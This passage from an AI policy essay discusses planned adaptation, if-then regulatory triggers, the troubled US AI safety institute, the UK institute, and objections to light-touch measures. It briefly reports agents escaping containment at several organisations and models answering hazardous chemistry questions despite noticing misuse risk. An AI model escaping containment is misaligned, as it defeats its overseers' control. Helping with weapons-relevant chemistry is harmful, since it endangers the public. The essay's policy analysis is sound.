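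*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes a more active kind of review, in which a government commits in advance to gathering new evidence and revising the rule in light of it. The US Clean Air Act comes close to this. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, though the agency has often missed that deadline. The law's purpose of protecting health has stayed the same while the agency has lowered the yearly limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre, set in 1997, to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. An AI law could similarly fund research on models below its threshold and require officials to respond to the results.

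### If-then rules

An if-then rule takes effect only when something specified happens, so legislators don't have to agree on a date.

The AI Act has a rule of this kind. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. This definition shouldn't go out of date, because the comparison moves with the technology. But it covers the leading models whether or not they are dangerous, and could miss an older model that turns out to be dangerous.

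Companies' voluntary policies have used more specific triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model gave significant help with making biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote the rule and could choose to be cautious when the evidence was unclear. A company facing a legal duty might use the same uncertainty to argue that the duty didn't apply yet.

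It is also hard to set a trigger that leaves enough time to act. Suppose a law requires strong protection for the weights of any model that scores 50 percent on a hacking test, and installing the protection takes a year. Under the figures used earlier to show how tests wear out, scores rise from 20 to 50 percent in about six months. To give a company a full year, the law would have to require it to start preparing when its models score about 6 percent. At that level, a few lucky answers could trigger the rule, and many companies would think the danger was still far away.

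Legislators may also prefer fixed dates, which companies can plan for more easily than an official's decision. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses until some months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case this took too long. The law that passed in 2026 kept the deadlines but no longer tied the start of the rules to the Commission's confirmation.

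### Were safety institutes the best use of the first window?

Any rule that depends on what a model can do requires somebody competent to test it. This is one reason to think advocates should have focused on institutions during the window after ChatGPT, as Leicht argued in December 2024. The new safety institutes had gained expertise and the respect of many groups. They also met little resistance, since companies have less reason to fight an office than binding rules. When a later window opened, politicians would listen to an established government body. Leicht would have put more effort into funding the institutes and writing them into law, and already considered the US institute vulnerable because the Biden administration had created it as part of a more contentious policy.

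The US institute survived Trump's return in January 2025 but has struggled since. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In August, members of Congress started asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

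Trump then ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). The institute got its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been getting requests to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear the White House could change or suppress the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

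The institute could use the money. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, even less than Transformer's estimate. The bill to put the institute into law, which a House committee approved unanimously in June, would authorise $20 million a year. But Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill also limited how many technical experts the institute could hire, and that Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove this limit too.

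The institute's work has continued in some form. In July its parent agency, NIST, launched a platform that grades AI models using its own exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they identified a risk of misuse. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. The partnership began in February 2025, 20 months before this first test appeared.

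The British institute has done much better. The Conservative government created it in 2023, and the Labour government that followed mostly kept its predecessor's commitments on AI safety. Both governments made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of the institute's main targets, according to Winter and Bullock. But LawAI (2026) lists the institute with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before late August 2026.

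Leicht was right that institutions are easier to create than binding rules and can outlast the policy that created them. The US case is less encouraging about their credibility, because the institute had little influence on the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, even though its parent department imposed them.

A law might not have prevented this. The British institute did well without one, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statute didn't protect it. Money and support from both main parties seem to have mattered more, though two countries are too few to be sure. A statute could still serve a narrower purpose, such as requiring the institute to publish its test results.

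### How strong are the objections?

Winter and Bullock say their measures would cost companies almost nothing. This is plausible for reporting, but they admit that audits are more of a burden. A security standard also isn't really voluntary for a company that relies on federal contracts. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that companies may learn to meet paperwork requirements while the danger continues, leaving officials with a false sense of control. Paz offers no data, but this possibility is a good reason for officials to run some tests themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose.

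The essay is less careful about the burden on everyone else. It says governments should devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to these measures, because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify it. That reasoning gives no way to rank the measures. Political capital is also limited, so an advocate who uses it on hiring reform has less for whistleblowers.

Libertarians object that a government with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Bullock (2026) accepts that nobody can promise otherwise, and relies on elected officials to supervise the agencies. For this reason the essay leaves out broad emergency powers, which a president could use to punish a company. It mentions the dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, in which, in its view, the government was already abusing such powers. Information and testing are much harder to abuse in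 this way. But the White House could keep an unwelcome test result secret, and supervision wouldn't help if elected officials were the ones hiding it. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that members of the Federal Trade Commission serve at the president's pleasure, which makes it harder for Congress to protect a new AI agency from political pressure.

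Courts could also take away the flexibility these laws are supposed to provide. In 2022 the Supreme Court said agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A threshold based on a statute from 1950, as the Biden reporting rule was, would be easy to challenge. Congress can reduce the risk by stating plainly that an agency may define "frontier model" and specifying what it has to consider. In 2025 the court upheld a broad power to raise money for phone and internet subsidies because Congress had given the agency enough guidance. Still, nobody can be sure how judges would treat an AI law until someone challenges one.

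Even a power that survives a court challenge doesn't protect anyone until an official uses it. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate once the need becomes clear, but they don't say what would make it clear. An if-then rule specifies part of this in advance, but whoever writes it has to predict which capability will matter. Without such a rule, officials could keep waiting for better evidence, as they did with the rules on private spaceflight.

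Calling measures "useful on any timeline" could also become a way to avoid choosing. The measures differ greatly in how long they take. A government could probably open a reporting line within months, but a good testing team takes years to build and is no use in the early scenario if it isn't ready in time. Some measures are also more controversial than others. Opposing a broad override of state laws, for example, involves an advocate in the main political fight over AI.

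Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should still support these measures, because they are more realistic, and keep asking for more. They were reasonably cautious about what was realistic, but in April 2026 they said nobody expected Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for a federal testing programme to pass, and by September its sponsors were pressing for a vote. A group that had supported only modest measures would have had little to offer them. A bill to fund testers also needs time from the same committees as a bill to block dangerous models, so a group with one meeting still has to choose which to ask for.
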